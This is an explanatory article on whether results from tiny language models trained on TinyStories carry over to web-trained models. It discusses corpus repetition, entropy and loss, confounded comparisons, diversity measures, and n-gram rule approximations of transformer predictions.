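# Whether findings from tiny story-trained language models hold for web-trained models

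## Story-trained models, web-trained models and the objection

Story-trained models are small language models trained only on short synthetic stories in simple English. The best-known collection of such stories is TinyStories, which two researchers at Microsoft released in 2023. A story-trained model may have a few million parameters, while a large commercial model has hundreds of billions. It usually trains in less than a day on a single graphics processor and still writes grammatical stories, so it is cheap to experiment on and comparatively easy to analyze. However, most researchers want to understand web-trained models, which are language models of any size trained on broad text collected from the internet. Whether findings from story-trained models hold for web-trained models is disputed, and the main reason for doubt is that the training stories repeat one another a great deal.

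### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, start out random. A training program runs the model on a lot of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. To produce a story, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

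Loss is the average surprise of the model at the true next token. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A loss of 1.18 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 31% for the true token (e^−1.18), and a loss of 2.02 nats to about 13%. Lower is better, but there is a floor. After "Lily went to the" the next word could be "park" or "shop" or "kitchen", and no amount of training settles which. Entropy is the average unpredictability that remains when a predictor has made the best possible use of everything that came before. A model's loss equals the entropy of the text plus a penalty for whatever the model gets wrong. So a low loss on children's stories may reflect a good model or merely an easy text, and the number alone does not separate the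 two.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The simplest predictors count n-grams in the training text. They look up the last few tokens and predict whatever followed them most often. After "once upon a", such a predictor gives "time", which is nearly always right. It cannot use anything earlier than those few tokens.

The neural networks in this debate are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). At every token, an attention head computes weights over the earlier tokens and brings in a weighted mixture of the information at their positions. The MLP processes each position separately. A neuron is one unit of the MLP, and its activation rises when the input contains what it responds to. A model's width is the number of values that represent each token between layers, and its embedding table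 stores the starting values for every token in the vocabulary.

### How TinyStories came about

In the early 2020s, web-trained models with around 125 million parameters could rarely keep a text coherent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English itself or the training text caused this. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store an enormous number of facts from many disciplines while learning grammar, and a small model may not have the capacity for both. To find out, they wanted a corpus that kept grammar, vocabulary, everyday facts and some reasoning but dropped most of the breadth of subject matter.

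In Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*, Ronen Eldan recalls that he got the idea of training language models on children's stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter. Large language models could write such stories in bulk, but the results were repetitive. Eldan estimates that when he simply asked GPT-4 for stories suited to four-year-olds, about a fifth were about children who go to the park and are scared of the slides.

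Eldan and Li's remedy was to randomize the prompts. They compiled about 1,500 basic words, sorted into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, a program randomly chose one word of each type and a subset of features such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. It then asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a story of a few paragraphs using them all. One prompt called for the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", with at least one dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm makes the roof fall on the decorations.

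The finished corpus has roughly two million stories. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, measured their average length at about 175 words, or some 350 million words in all. The drawn words and features were the only variety Eldan and Li deliberately added, since the rest of the prompt was a fixed template. Everything else in the stories depended on what the two large models tended to write.

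### What Eldan and Li claimed in 2023

Their main claim was about size. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with a single transformer layer, could write fluent and mostly consistent stories several paragraphs long. To measure this, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, had each model complete every opening ten times, and had GPT-4 grade the completions as a teacher would grade a pupil's. Some of the resulting averages, out of 10:

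| Model | Loss on held-out stories | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story-trained, width 64, 12 layers | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 |
| Story-trained, width 256, 12 layers | 1.34 | 7.80 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| Story-trained, width 768, 1 layer | 1.54 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| Story-trained, width 768, 8 layers | 1.18 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-2 small, web-trained, 125M | – | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
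| GPT-2 large, web-trained, 774M | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The comparison people remember is with GPT2-XL, a web-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one prompt, Tom serves Jane some soup, and Jane tastes it and makes a face. GPT2-XL continued with a quarrel in which Jane demands her soup "old and fresh". In the continuation from a story-trained model with 28 million parameters, Jane finds the soup bitter, Tom apologises, and they settle on bread and cheese. However, the graded table stops at GPT-2 large, so the claim that GPT2-XL does worse than the story-trained model rests on completions printed side by side.

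The parameter counts also need care. Eldan and Li wrote that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens of their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Finke and colleagues used the full vocabulary of 50,257 and counted 68 million parameters in TinyStories-33M. More than half of these are in the embedding table, which has 768 values for each of the 50,257 tokens, or 38.6 million in total. The count in the model's name excludes this table, and Finke and colleagues note that this practice has already caused misunderstandings.

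Eldan and Li made two further claims that matter more for research than the soup example. They reported that their small models behaved like large ones in several respects, including how the best model size grows with the computing budget and the trade-off between width and depth. They also found the small models easier to interpret, with attention heads and neurons that seemed to have recognisable functions, though they called this evidence preliminary.

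Other researchers have used TinyStories to study how language models work. The forum post *SimpleStories*, which announced Finke and colleagues' replacement corpus, describes TinyStories as a widely used toy setup for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's components do. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of a geometric regularity in the last layer of trained networks, used TinyStories in place of a large corpus. The paper justifies this choice by saying that TinyStories concentrates on core linguistic structure and reasoning, and that its small vocabulary supplies many examples of each token. This treats the stories as representative of language in general, which critics dispute.

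### The objection

The complaint usually arrives compressed into one sentence, roughly "it's only TinyStories". Spelled out, it has four steps.

1. The stories are low in entropy and follow templates, sequences of words or word classes that recur across many texts.
2. Short patterns, of the kind that a table of n-grams holds, are enough to predict such text.
3. Fluency on the stories therefore does not show competence in language.
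4. Findings about the inside of a story-trained model therefore need not hold for web-trained models.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, made the clearest case against treating fluency as evidence of general capability. They distinguished text that is easy for a person to read from text that is statistically simple, meaning that it has low entropy, high redundancy and a narrow range of token sequences. They argued that tiny models succeed because of statistical simplicity rather than readability, and warned that coherent output from a model trained on narrow synthetic data can give a "misleading impression of general capability". Their experiments dealt with generated text. Doubts about the models' internals come from interpretability researchers, sometimes the same ones who use TinyStories. *SimpleStories* quotes a complaint from the interpretability team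 at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that TinyStories is "very formulaic". *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) experimented on models trained on TinyStories and expected to find no highly intricate circuits in them, a circuit being a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. It did expect simpler circuits, such as the one that completes "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

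Each of the four steps can fail while the others hold, so evidence for the first does not establish the last.

Repetition is a property of a particular corpus, and a different generator can reduce it. Finke and colleagues tried to reduce it in SimpleStories by prescribing details such as the topic, style and first letter of each story. If they succeeded, the claim about templates would be weaker for their corpus, but a model trained on it might still do well enough using short patterns.

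The entropy of the stories and how well short patterns predict them are also separate measurements. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is given *everything* before it, whereas an n-gram table uses only the last few tokens. In one of Eldan and Li's test prompts, Anne has candy in her left pocket and chocolate in her right, and her mother asks what is in the left one. The answer is practically certain, so it adds almost nothing to the entropy of the text, but the few words just before it do not determine it. The story-trained model with 28 million parameters continued the prompt by saying that it was a piece of candy, while the one-layer model with 21 million continued with Anne saying, "No, I found it in my pocket." A string of random digits, by contrast, has the highest possible entropy, yet no model can predict it better than a table of counts.

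Short patterns may account for most of the predictions, but loss is an average over all tokens, and the few tokens that need more than a short pattern may be the ones where grammar or plot matters. A model could rely on short patterns most of the time and still have learned, for example, subject–verb agreement that works in sentences unlike any in its stories. It is just as possible that a model tracks characters across a whole page but fails as soon as the text is no longer a story. Eldan and Li conceded something close to this when they wrote that they could not rule out "complex template matching", in which a model reuses the abstract plot of a training story with new details. Unlike further statistics about the corpus, tests on language outside the stories address these possibilities directly.

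The least secure inference is from how the models behave to how they work inside. A model with a poor command of English may still build the same component for copying a name from earlier in the text as a large web-trained model, because both are transformers with the same training objective. A story-trained model may also pass every grammar test using different mechanisms from those in a web-trained model. Ellie Pavlick, a language model researcher at Brown University, compared the problem in Quanta Magazine to that of laboratory mice, which may be good models of human vision but bad models of human depression, so researchers have to check case by case.

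### Two variables, four kinds of model

Much of the argument over TinyStories involves comparing a small story-trained model with a large web-trained one. These models differ in both size and training text, so the comparison alone can't separate the effects of the two. Listing the combinations of size and training text makes this problem easier to see.

| | Story text | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | Eldan and Li's models, from 1 million to about 80 million parameters | Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's models of up to 33 million parameters on filtered web pages |
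| **Large model** | Almost empty | GPT2-XL and everything since |

("Large" is relative. GPT2-XL is tiny by the standards of 2026, but it has more than fifty times the parameters of the model that beat it at the soup prompt.)

Write q(size, text) for whatever is under study: a grammar score, or the share of neurons with a readable role. Then

q(large, web) − q(small, story) = [q(small, web) − q(small, story)] + [q(large, web) − q(small, web)].

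The difference between a small story-trained model and a large web-trained model is the sum of two effects, that of changing the text at small size and that of changing the size on web text. Comparing only these two models doesn't show how much each effect contributes. Eldan and Li found readable neurons in a story-trained model with 1 million parameters, but neither of the two neurons they inspected in GPT2-XL was readable. The cause could have been the smaller network, the simpler text or both.

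The effect of text may also vary with model size. Eldan and Li started from the hypothesis that broad text overwhelms small models in particular. If that is right, switching from web pages to stories helps a small model much more than a large one, and a text effect measured in small models would overstate the effect in large ones. Training a large model only on stories would check this directly, but hardly anyone has reason to do so, because a few hundred million words of children's fiction is very little text for a model with billions of parameters.

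The comparison with GPT2-XL shows this problem most clearly. Timothy Nguyen, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's trouble with the task was perhaps unsurprising given its very different training data, and that a toddler who practises only toddler tasks might outdo an adult at them. GPT2-XL did better on one of Eldan and Li's own prompts, in which a mother is asked what language people speak in France. It answered correctly, while the story-trained model with 28 million parameters had the mother say that they speak English. In the same article, Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence raised a different concern, that GPT-4 may give higher scores to models it helped to train. He did not think this would affect comparisons among story-trained models, and it probably would not, since they would all benefit.

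The remedy is to change one factor at a time. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick changed the text. They trained models of the same sizes on stories, other synthetic prose and web pages, with about a billion tokens of each and ten passes over each corpus. A difference between two models of equal size therefore probably comes from the text.

Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) observe in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* that earlier work on small models often changed the amount of data, the tokenizer or the tests along with the corpus. They took care to avoid this when they compared the 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica with BabyLM, a mixture of child-directed speech, dialogue and other mostly simple text. They matched the two corpora by number of words, but BabyLM still had 1.37 times as many tokens.

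Such differences can be large enough to matter. Finke and colleagues trained one architecture on SimpleStories twice, first with GPT-2's tokenizer and then with their own, which has 4,096 tokens. The switch raised the coherence score, graded by a large language model, by 26.7 points out of 100 and cut the total parameter count from 65 million to 35 million. Someone comparing only the parameter counts and scores would have concluded that the smaller model writes better.

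### Pattern, magnitude and ranking

"Does it carry over?" is three questions, and a finding can pass one and fail another.

A *pattern* transfers when the same effect appears in the larger or web-trained model, even if the effect is stronger or weaker there. With a fixed computation budget C, an engineer can train a bigger model for fewer steps or a smaller one for more, and some model size N gives the lowest loss. Earlier studies of large models had found that this best size follows a power law, N ∝ C^α. Eldan and Li also found something close to a power law on TinyStories, but they had so few data points that they called the result less than conclusive. If the result holds up, the pattern appears in models trained on either kind of text.

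*Magnitude* is a stricter test, since the effect must also have the same size. In the scaling example, the magnitude is the exponent α, which the two earlier studies that Eldan and Li cite put at about 0.7 and 0.5. (Their text also says that α is greater than 1, which must be a slip.) With a hundred times the computation, the model should be 25 times larger if the exponent is 0.7, but only 10 times larger if it is 0.5. When two studies of large models differ by that much, an exponent from children's stories is a poor basis for planning a large run, even if the power law itself is universal.

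A *ranking* transfers when the small experiment puts the alternatives in the same order as the large one would. Eldan and Li saw hints that models with more layers are better at keeping track of characters and events, while wider models with fewer layers are better at recalling facts. Someone building a large model to follow long plots might therefore choose a deep, narrow design over a shallow, wide one. Both designs will score far higher at large scale than in the story experiment, so the small-scale scores don't predict the large-scale ones, but the choice is still sound if the deep design stays ahead. Bhagavatula singled out this result as one that would be "really cool" if it held in larger models, which implies that nobody had shown this by 2023.

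A ranking can hold even when the magnitudes change, because only the order has to stay the same. But the ranking also depends on the test. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, Vaira and colleagues found that the BabyLM-trained model beat its Britannica-trained counterpart in all 20 matched comparisons. On a task about which objects are in which boxes after a series of moves, the Britannica-trained model won 18 of the 20. Both results come from the same pairs of small models, so the two corpora had no single ranking even among small models.

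## How repetitive the story corpora are

The objection's first step is a claim about the text, so researchers can test it without training story models and web models side by side. They have counted phrases, compressed the files and looked for recurring sentence patterns in TinyStories, and it is repetitive on all of these measures. How repetitive it is depends a great deal on the measure, and a few of the published figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

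### Stock phrases

The most direct measure of repetition is the share of stories that contain a given phrase. Finke and colleagues took a random tenth of TinyStories and of SimpleStories, counted every four-word phrase, and skipped phrases that shared more than two words with a more common one.

| Rank | TinyStories | Share | SimpleStories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once upon a time | 59.4% | took a deep breath | 7.5% |
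| 2 | there was a little | 28.2% | the sun began to | 5.0% |
| 3 | a little girl named | 16.5% | from that day on | 4.3% |
| 5 | from that day on | 9.7% | felt a rush of | 3.5% |
| 10 | went to the park | 4.3% | thought for a moment | 2.8% |
| 20 | they like to play | 3.4% | the magic of the | 2.1% |

The four most common phrases in TinyStories, down to "a time there was" at 11.6%, all appear in one opening, "Once upon a time there was a little girl named". Finke and colleagues attribute the extreme values to near-identical first sentences. The rest of the list fits this explanation, since the top phrase in TinyStories is eight times as common as the top phrase in SimpleStories, but the twentieth is only 1.6 times as common as its counterpart.

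The share of stories that contain a phrase can be converted to bits of information, since an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Learning that a TinyStories story contains "once upon a time" gives 0.75 bits (p = 0.594), less than the 1 bit from a fair coin toss. Learning that a SimpleStories story contains "took a deep breath" gives 3.7 bits (p = 0.075).

*Linguistic Collapse* defends TinyStories by pointing out that its token frequencies follow a distribution similar to that of real human language. This doesn't answer the complaint about repetition, because token frequencies ignore order and would stay the same if every word in the corpus were shuffled. Phrase frequencies don't answer it either. Finke and colleagues found that phrase frequencies in both TinyStories and SimpleStories approximately follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional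 to its rank.

### How SimpleStories varies its stories

The random words in Eldan and Li's prompts have to appear somewhere in the story, but the language model still chooses the opening. Finke and colleagues targeted the opening, where a different first word can change everything the model writes after it. They asked GPT-4o-mini to start each story, if possible, with a word of a given class and initial letter, such as a noun beginning with p. A program draws the letters according to their frequencies in a reference corpus.

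The prompt also replaces the three required words with a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature. In the sample prompt these are responsibility, secret societies, lyric and inner monologue. The published lists contain 63 themes, 48 topics, 23 styles and 26 narrative features, which gives about 1.8 million possible combinations for the two million English stories. Half of the stories must also demonstrate a point of grammar, such as relative clauses, and a third must adopt a persona, such as a pedant or someone evil.

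But the corpus uses far fewer combinations than this. To save money, Finke and colleagues asked for several stories at a time with the same settings, twelve in the sample prompt. They did tell GPT-4o-mini in that prompt never to start two stories the same way.

It is also unclear how closely GPT-4o-mini followed the instructions. Finke and colleagues gave it finished stories and asked it to pick the original settings from the full lists. It identified the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. These rates are all well above chance, which is below 5% for each list, but the style instructions may not have changed the text much if the model could identify the style in only one story out of seven. Finke and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because a better judge might recover more.

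### Compression and overlap between stories

Phrase lists only show the most frequent repetitions. Three other measures summarise repetition across a whole sample.

- The *compression ratio* is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so a higher ratio means more repetition.
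- *Self-BLEU* compares the texts in a sample with one another. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many short n-grams one text shares with another. Self-BLEU averages it over pairs of texts from the same corpus, so a higher value means that the texts resemble one another more.
- *N-gram diversity* is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. Here a higher value means less repetition.

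Finke and colleagues computed the compression ratio and Self-BLEU on 1,000 random stories from each corpus, and SimpleStories scored significantly lower on both. They also measured the diversity of n-grams from 1 to 10 words long, and SimpleStories scored higher, particularly for longer n-grams. The agreement between compression ratio and Self-BLEU is somewhat informative because the two don't always agree. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared ten or so such scores on news summaries and found only a weak correlation between these two.

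The same paper warns that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. A set of news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. Longer texts tend to look more repetitive, and SimpleStories stories average 225 words, against 175 for TinyStories. The extra length therefore probably makes SimpleStories look more repetitive relative to TinyStories than it is, and the real difference in repetition may be larger than the measured one.

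### Templates of word classes

Two phrases can follow the same grammatical pattern but share almost no words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, give the examples "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun, a preposition, an article, an adjective and a noun.

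To find such patterns, a program tags every word and punctuation mark with its class and looks for sequences of tags that recur across the corpus. The templates are the hundred most frequent sequences of a chosen length. The *template rate* is the percentage of texts with at least one template, and *templates per token* is the number of templates divided by the number of words.

Finke and colleagues looked for templates six tags long. TinyStories had a template rate of 100 and 0.026 templates per token, or about 4.6 templates per story at its average story length. SimpleStories had a template rate of 88.9 and 0.016 templates per token, or about 3.6 templates per story at its average length.

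The rate of 100 looks unreliable. In the detailed breakdown, the template that matches "a little girl named Lily." occurs in 100.0% of TinyStories, and the next most common one occurs in 34.0%. The 100.0% is hard to believe because a close variant ("was a little boy named Mark") occurs in only 29.9%. The true rate may still be close to 100, since the average story has 4.6 templates and few stories would have none. Templates per token is the more reliable measure. Even after subtracting one template from every story, TinyStories would have about 0.020 per word, still more than SimpleStories.

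High template rates are also common outside children's stories. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B, a web-trained model, continue random 100-token excerpts from its training corpus, 82.6% of the continuations contained a template, and there were 0.012 templates per token. When they gave it instructions for writing textbooks, blog posts and stories, these figures rose to 99.1% and 0.014. The comparison with story corpora is rough because each corpus has its own hundred templates and text lengths differ, but SimpleStories, at 0.016 templates per token, is close to ordinary model-written prose, and TinyStories has nearly twice as many. Shaib and colleagues also found more templates in models' output on tasks such as summarisation than in the human-written reference texts. Some of the repetition in story corpora therefore probably comes from a general tendency of large language models, which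 prompting can reduce but may not remove.

SimpleStories also repeats stock phrases. Four of its twenty most common phrases are "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of", "felt the weight of" and "felt a sense of", though each occurs in less than 4% of stories. Finke and colleagues largely removed the stock opening, but GPT-4o-mini's stock way of describing emotions remains.

Finke and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to grade 200 sets of four stories each. It rated SimpleStories as much more diverse in content and style, with no significant difference in simplicity. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o-mini also generated one of the corpora. A standard readability formula puts SimpleStories at a school grade level of 3.1 and TinyStories at 2.6, so the extra variety came with slightly harder text. Together, the measurements show that SimpleStories is clearly less repetitive than TinyStories,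 and that the difference also appears in the weights of models trained on the two corpora, but they don't show how close SimpleStories comes to web text.

### Distinct n-grams in stories and on the web

Story corpora should be compared with web text using samples of the same size, because the proportion of distinct n-grams falls as a corpus grows and more of them repeat. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026), a corpus of synthetic children's stories in Indian languages, reports that between 25% and 69% of its two-word sequences are distinct, depending on the language. In the version of TinyStories that Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used, the equivalent figure for pairs of tokens is 0.3%. Most of this difference probably comes from corpus size rather than style, since their version has 4.9 million stories and the Indian corpus has roughly 5,000 to 13,000 per language.

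Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick avoided this problem by drawing 100 million tokens from each corpus and counting the distinct n-grams. The corpora fell into two clusters. TinyStories and the authors' own synthetic corpora, the LlamaTales series, had few distinct n-grams. FineWeb, which consists of heavily filtered web pages, had far more, and so did Dolma and SlimPajama, two large collections for training web models. Counts over the full training sets of about a billion tokens show the size of the gap:

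| Distinct n-grams, in millions | TinyStories | LlamaTales-Jr | LlamaTales-GRE | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 42.6 |
| 4 tokens | 87.5 | 110 | 161 | 574 |
| 8 tokens | 502 | 648 | 688 | 943 |

FineWeb has 15 times as many distinct token pairs as TinyStories, but only 6.6 times as many distinct four-token sequences and 1.9 times as many distinct eight-token sequences. The ratio shrinks because long sequences rarely repeat exactly in any corpus. Even in TinyStories, the number of distinct eight-token sequences is 55% of the total, compared with 94% in FineWeb. So the stories reuse short phrases heavily but are far from being copies of one another.

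Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also trained models on two LlamaTales corpora, which help to identify the cause of the repetition. LlamaTales-Jr repeats the TinyStories procedure with a different generator, Llama 3.1 8B. LlamaTales-GRE was made with the same generator and story features, but the prompts asked for adult fiction with vocabulary from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. It is almost as difficult as FineWeb by readability formulas, yet FineWeb has 3.6 times as many distinct four-token sequences. Versions about history, sports and news are also in the low-diversity cluster. Simple vocabulary and childish subjects therefore can't be the main reason the stories are repetitive. The likelier explanation is that all of the synthetic corpora came from one or two language models responding to a fixed prompt template, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't test this by varying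 the number of generators or templates.

FineWeb contains 5.1 million different words, about 80 times as many as TinyStories. English doesn't have five million words in any ordinary sense, so many of these must be names, numbers, misspellings and fragments of web addresses. They raise the web's n-gram diversity without requiring any more grammar.

### Loss as a measure of the text

N-gram counts measure repetition, while the loss of a good model comes closer to measuring entropy. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories for four passes and reached a loss of about 1.11 nats on held-out stories. Perplexity converts this into a number of options:

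perplexity = e^loss = e^1.11 ≈ 3.0.

A predictor that always had to choose among three equally likely tokens would have roughly the same loss as this model, about 1.11 nats per token. Loss can't fall below entropy, so the entropy of the stories is at most that high.

Per-token loss depends on how the tokenizer splits words. Suppose a model gives the word "decorations" a probability of 5%, which is a loss of 3.0 nats. If the tokenizer treats the word as one token, the average loss on it is 3.0 nats and the perplexity is 20. If the tokenizer splits it into "decor" and "ations", the loss might be 2.9 nats on the first piece and 0.1 on the second. The total is the same, but the average is now 1.5 nats and the perplexity 4.5, although the model has predicted the word equally well. Nguyen's 1.11 and the 1.18 that Eldan and Li reported for one of their models therefore don't show which model predicts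 better, because the tokenizers had different vocabularies. A fair comparison would divide the total loss by the number of words or characters.

Nguyen also trained models on Wikipedia with the same tokenizer, which allows a more direct comparison of the texts. After one pass over each corpus, models with 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.22 nats per token on TinyStories and 2.26 on Wikipedia (perplexities of about 3.4 and 9.6). The Wikipedia model had nine times as much training text, at 4.4 billion tokens against 480 million, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain its higher loss. The test sets were small, with 100 stories and ten Wikipedia passages of 2,048 tokens each, but a gap of about one nat per token is too large for that to explain.

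Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found a similar gap with models they hadn't trained. They averaged each corpus's perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B, and got 3.9 for TinyStories, 5.2 for LlamaTales-Jr, 5.5 for LlamaTales-GRE and 9.3 for FineWeb. The figures for the three synthetic corpora may be somewhat too low. TinyStories had been public for a year or so before these models came out and may have been in their training text, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was used to generate the LlamaTales corpora.

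The frequency of "once upon a time", the best-known statistic about TinyStories, explains little of how low these losses are, so the low entropy must come from the rest of the text. A loss of 1.11 nats is 1.6 bits per token, or about 6.4 bits for four average tokens. If a model gives the phrase a 59% probability as an opening, its loss on all four words together is about 0.75 bits. This reduces the story's total loss by less than 6 bits, which is under 2% of the more than 300 bits in a story of some 200 tokens.

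### What the counts leave out

Repetitive text can still require grammar and attention to events, as in the prompt about Anne's pockets. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick reprint a similar case from the training stories, in which a boy named Tim plays ball with a man in the park until the man takes the ball and runs away. A sensible continuation depends on who has the ball, which a count of four-word phrases does not capture. Templates have the same limitation. The one behind "a little girl named Lily." fixes where the name goes, but a model still has to write "she" rather than "he" two sentences later.

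Average loss is nearly as insensitive to such cases. Suppose one token in fifty depends on keeping track of the characters, and a model that can't do this gives the correct token a probability of 50%, while a better model gives it 100%. The failure adds only (ln 2)/50, or 0.014 nats, to the average loss. The gap between TinyStories and Wikipedia is about 75 times as large.

Some structure extends beyond the n-grams that Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick counted, which were at most eight tokens long. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how Hₙ, the entropy of the next token given only the last n tokens, falls as n grows. If short patterns captured all the structure, Hₙ would stop falling after a few tokens. Counting can't give a reliable estimate of Hₙ for long contexts, because almost every long context occurs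 only once. Cagnetta and colleagues instead trained models on increasing amounts of text and used their losses at each context length as upper bounds on Hₙ.

They found that Hₙ keeps falling in both TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and described the decline with a power law:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−γ,

where H∞ is the entropy that remains with unlimited context. The exponent γ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. By this formula, doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining excess in TinyStories and 17% in WikiText. The statistical correlation between two tokens also declined as a power of the distance between them, with exponents of 0.88 ± 0.06 and 0.94 ± 0.16, which agree within the margins of error. In WikiText, however, the correlation followed a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, whereas a single power law described TinyStories over a wide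 range of distances.

Both kinds of text show a gradual gain from longer context, at somewhat different rates. The measurements reach only a few tens of tokens because the models didn't have enough training data to use anything further back. That covers a few sentences, which is enough for much of syntax and many pronouns but too short for the plot of a whole story.

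## How much of a model's output short word patterns can reproduce

The objection's second step is that short patterns are enough to predict the stories. Nguyen ran the most detailed test of this, comparing the predictions of trained transformers with those of rules based on counts of short patterns in the training text. For 79% of tokens in TinyStories and 68% in Wikipedia, some rule had the same top prediction as the model. Nguyen picked the rule for each token by comparing all the rules with the model's prediction, so these figures support the objection less strongly than they seem to.

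### How the rules work

Each rule uses up to seven of the tokens before the one to predict. It can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the phrase "the tired dog", a rule that drops "tired" looks up what came after "the dog" in the training text. A rule that replaces "tired" with a wildcard looks up what came after "the * dog", which also matches "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". Nguyen meant the three operations as rough counterparts of what an attention head can do with a token.

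A rule turns the context C into a pattern S(C), and its prediction is a ratio of counts in the training text:

R(t | C) = (number of times t follows S(C)) / (number of times any token follows S(C)).

One of Nguyen's examples is a held-out story about a rhinoceros, which contains the sentence "Roxy loved to climb." The tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "oxy", so the five tokens before "climb" are a full stop, "R", "oxy", "loved" and "to". Looking up the exact name is almost useless because "oxy loved" occurs only four times in the training data, while "loved to" occurs 546,806 times. The rule that came closest to the model's output keeps the full stop, drops one piece of the name, replaces the other with a wildcard, and keeps "loved to". This pattern, ". * loved to", also matches "She loved to" and "Tim loved to" at the start of a sentence.

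Suppose this pattern occurred 1,000 times in the training stories, followed by "play" 600 times, "sing" 300 times and "climb" 100 times. The rule would then give these words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose also that the model gives them 50%, 20% and 20%, with the last 10% on "run". Nguyen's main measure of the distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

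d = ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

A program computes this distance for every rule and selects the closest rule. It then checks whether that rule and the model assign the highest probability to the same token.

In the real example, the rule and the model both predicted "play". This counts as a match even though the story continues with "climb", because the test compares the rule with the model, not with the text. The next sentence begins "She climbed". There, the pattern "loved to climb * She" correctly predicted "climbed", but the model predicted "would", so this counts as a mismatch.

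Nguyen gives the number of different rules as 378. (This is probably a slip. His counts for limits of one to six tokens are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233, and the same counting method gives 610 for seven.)

### How often a rule matches the model

The table shows the percentage of the model's top predictions that the rules reproduced. "Best rule" is the rule closest to the model's prediction at each token. Back-off, a much simpler method, does not use the model's prediction. It finds the longest run of preceding tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training text, and predicts the token that most often followed it.

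| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, best rule | 30.0 | 45.1 | 55.0 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| TinyStories, back-off | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia, best rule | 24.3 | 39.7 | 49.8 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia, back-off | 24.3 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

Nguyen measured distance for these best-rule figures by the largest difference in the probability of any single token. The measure from the worked example gives slightly lower final figures, 78.0% for TinyStories and 65.0% for Wikipedia.

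Back-off gains little after four tokens, probably because longer runs have usually occurred only once or twice, if at all. The best-rule figures keep rising, partly because the rules use more context and partly because each extra token multiplies the number of rules to choose from by about 2.6.

The story-trained model's top prediction was the true next token 69.6% of the time. Nguyen calls the 78% match "perhaps a remarkably high figure" in comparison, but the comparison is a bit misleading. The entropy of the stories limits how often any model can predict the next token, whereas a complete description of the model would match its top prediction 100% of the time, because the model's parameters and the context determine that prediction.

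### What choosing the rule afterwards adds

Nguyen also reported results for smaller sets of rules. The smallest set contains only unbroken runs of the last few tokens. A larger one contains every subset of the last seven tokens, without wildcards. With seven tokens of context, the matches were:

| Rules available | Number of rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off, no choice | – | 56.7 | 43.9 |
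| Unbroken runs | 8 | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| All subsets | 128 | 71.2 | 59.0 |
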